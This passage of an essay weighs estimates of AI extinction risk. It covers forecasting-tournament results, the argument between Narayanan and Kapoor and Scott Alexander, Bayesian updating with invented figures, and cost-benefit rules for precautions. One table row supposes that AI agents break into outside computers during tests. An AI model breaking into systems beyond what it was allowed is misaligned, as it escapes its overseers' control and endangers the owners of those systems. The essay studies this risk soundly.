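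The groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. Two readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary made points about such arguments that both seem right. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on them, because there are no historical examples. The other replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

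Different values explain little of this disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyzed what prominent AI optimists and pessimists said on a popular podcast, likewise found that they differ mainly about causes and forecasts. But different forecasts for the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either. FRI's participants proposed about 250 questions to settle their differences by 2030, and the answer to one of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

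### What the 2025 accuracy check shows

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

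The experts were better on AI, but over all 38 questions the groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

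The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress is a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but by their own reasoning, not by much. A survey after the tournament asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the median chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The sceptics in the 2023 study already thought very capable AI was 90% likely by 2100 and still gave a risk of 0.12%. Their doubt was mostly about whether such an AI would destroy humanity, and results in mathematics competitions can't test that.

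Faster progress could still affect the sceptics' estimates by changing when the danger comes. If AI overtakes humans centuries before 2450, some of the danger they spread over a thousand years would fall in this century instead, though nobody has worked out how much.

### Is any number good enough?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should ignore all these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, but Narayanan and Kapoor say no reference class is close enough to AI extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they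 call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, the 75th-percentile estimate among experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among superforecasters.

A forecaster's good track record doesn't help, they argue, because scoring can't in practice detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never reports less than 1%. With events of every probability from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate forecaster would come out ahead on a common scoring rule.

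This figure is less damaging than it looks. It is large because the two forecasters are judged on different events, most of which are not rare. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. If 1% were right, the chance that none of them happened would be only 5% (0.99^300), so 300 well-chosen questions would be enough to detect the exaggeration. This does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, since someone who is good at forecasting floods and coups may have no special skill at forecasting AI.

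They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They leave aside reasons the estimates might be too low, since they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict other people's freedom.

Scott Alexander answered a similar argument by the economist Tyler Cowen in the Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He argues that if a hundred-mile-long alien starship approached the Earth, we would have no base rate for what happened next, but that would be no reason to assume we were safe. He also shows how easy it is to find rival base rates. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero, but he says that each more intelligent human ancestor wiped out the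 one before, which suggests a risk near 100%. The fossil record is much less clear than that. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

Alexander's criticism only partly applies to Narayanan and Kapoor, because they do not claim that everything will be fine. But they do say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and one of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the published figures deserve little trust. That should make a reader less sure of any estimate, high or low, but it doesn't favour doing nothing.

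### Two readers and the same evidence

Suppose two readers want to estimate the probability of AI doom by 2100. One starts at 0.5%, the rate from counting two hundred separate claims, and the other starts at 10%, the rate from counting eight types of hazard. They agree about how to interpret three pieces of evidence. The percentages in the second and third columns, and the likelihood ratios calculated from them, are invented to show the method.

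| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if doom is coming | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.5% | 10% |
| AI improves faster than most forecasters expected | 60% | 30% | 2 | 1.0% | 18% |
| AI agents break into outside computers during tests | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 25% |
| No AI system has caused mass deaths so far | 72% | 90% | 0.8 | 1.2% | 21% |

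The first reader's odds go from 1/199 to

1/199 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4/199

which is a probability of about 1.2%. The second reader's go from 1/9 to 2.4/9, or about 21%. Each ratio has to allow for the evidence above it. Break-ins are less surprising once AI has become very capable, for example, so someone who judged them in isolation might give them too much weight.

Both readers have more than doubled their estimates, but because they multiplied their odds by the same numbers, the second reader's odds are still 22 times the first's. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 9.5 to about 20 percentage points. More evidence of this kind will not change the ratio of their odds, although enough of it would eventually push both probabilities towards 0 or 100%. To agree sooner, they have to argue about whether to count claims or hazards.

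The first reader would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 22 to reach even the second reader's starting point. In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a sceptic gives a 1% chance of catastrophe and considers a question about events before 2030 that is about as informative as the better ones their participants found. The sceptic would go up to 3.37% if the event happened and down to 0.41% if it didn't. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 3.5 and 0.4. Moving the first reader to 10% would take two or three independent alarming results, each with a ratio of about 3.5.

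A common mistake is to count the same evidence twice. If the second reader hears that half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance of extinction, and multiplies the odds by another 3, the estimate rises from 21% to 44%. But if the researchers are worried because of the same progress and the same break-ins the reader has already counted, their concern adds almost nothing. It should count separately only to the extent that they know something the reader doesn't, or judge the evidence better. A reader who starts from the researchers' 10%, instead of from a count of hazards, should leave out anything the researchers already knew when they answered. Sceptics can make the same mistake by taking the superforecasters' 0.38% and reducing it because nothing has ever wiped out humanity, which the superforecasters had already considered.

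Evidence about AI can raise the probability above the 0.5% base rate, so treating that rate as a maximum is another mistake. The clerk's base rate was 2%, and the smell of smoke raised her estimate to 42%. Good evidence that AI systems can be controlled should likewise lower both readers' estimates below where they started.

### When a small probability justifies action

A probability doesn't say what to do until someone compares the cost of a precaution with the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs C and fully prevents a loss of L, which has a probability p, it pays on average when

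p > C/L

Suppose that evacuating the office costs $2,000 in lost work and avoids $1 million of harm if there is a fire. The ratio of cost to avoided harm (C/L) is 0.2%, so people should leave whenever the chance of fire is above 1 in 500. If one alarm in 50 is for a real fire, they should leave every time, even though nearly every alarm is false.

Few precautions remove all of the risk. One that removes a share f of it is worth taking when p is greater than C/(fL). A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly argued that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk, and that they can't learn this from a probability of doom alone.

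The next table applies the rule to two imaginary AI policies, using a loss of $100 trillion. That is roughly one year of the world's economic output and far too low a figure for human extinction. The other figures are invented too.

| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Pays if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and inspection | $100 billion | 10% | 1% |
| A long pause in AI development | $5 trillion | 50% | 10% |

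Both readers should support inspections, which are cheap, but their disagreement about the base rate means that only the second should support a pause, which is expensive. Similarly, when FRI's superforecasters were asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among different risks, they gave AI the largest share, although their median estimate of the chance of extinction was under half a percent. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

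The rule already includes the direct cost of false alarms. If one alarm in 200 is real, obeying them all costs 200C and saves L, which is worthwhile if C/L is below 1 in 200. It leaves out the harm that false alarms do to later warnings. If each one makes people slower to respond next time, at a further cost F, the precaution pays only when

p > (C + F)/(L + F)

In the office example, if F is $8,000, the threshold rises from 0.2% to about 1%. A precaution can also do direct harm, as the American swine flu campaign did in 1976. These drawbacks are a good reason to choose measures that people can repeat without losing patience, and to avoid announcing a 5% risk as a certainty.

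The rule breaks down if someone claims that the loss is infinite. C/L is then zero, and any precaution is justified at any probability above zero. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. They say that some people worried about AI reason this way because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might ever be born. By the same logic, William Miller's neighbours should have abandoned their farms on the slightest chance that he was right, but they should also have stayed if a rival prophet threatened them with damnation for leaving.

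This is a strong objection to infinite stakes, but not to acting on a risk of around 1%. An American's lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is also about 1 in 100, and few people would compare wearing a seat belt to accepting Pascal's wager. The inspections in the table are worthwhile at a risk just above 1%, even though the calculation assumes a finite loss and leaves out future generations.

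Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about large but finite losses. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify drastic measures, so acting on an unreliable estimate of 1% can do a great deal of damage. In the example, if both readers' final estimates were ten times too high, the first would waste about $90 billion on inspections, and the second about $4 trillion on a pause. If the first reader's estimate were instead too low, and the true risk were 12% rather than 1.2%, refusing to support a pause would cost about $1 trillion on average.
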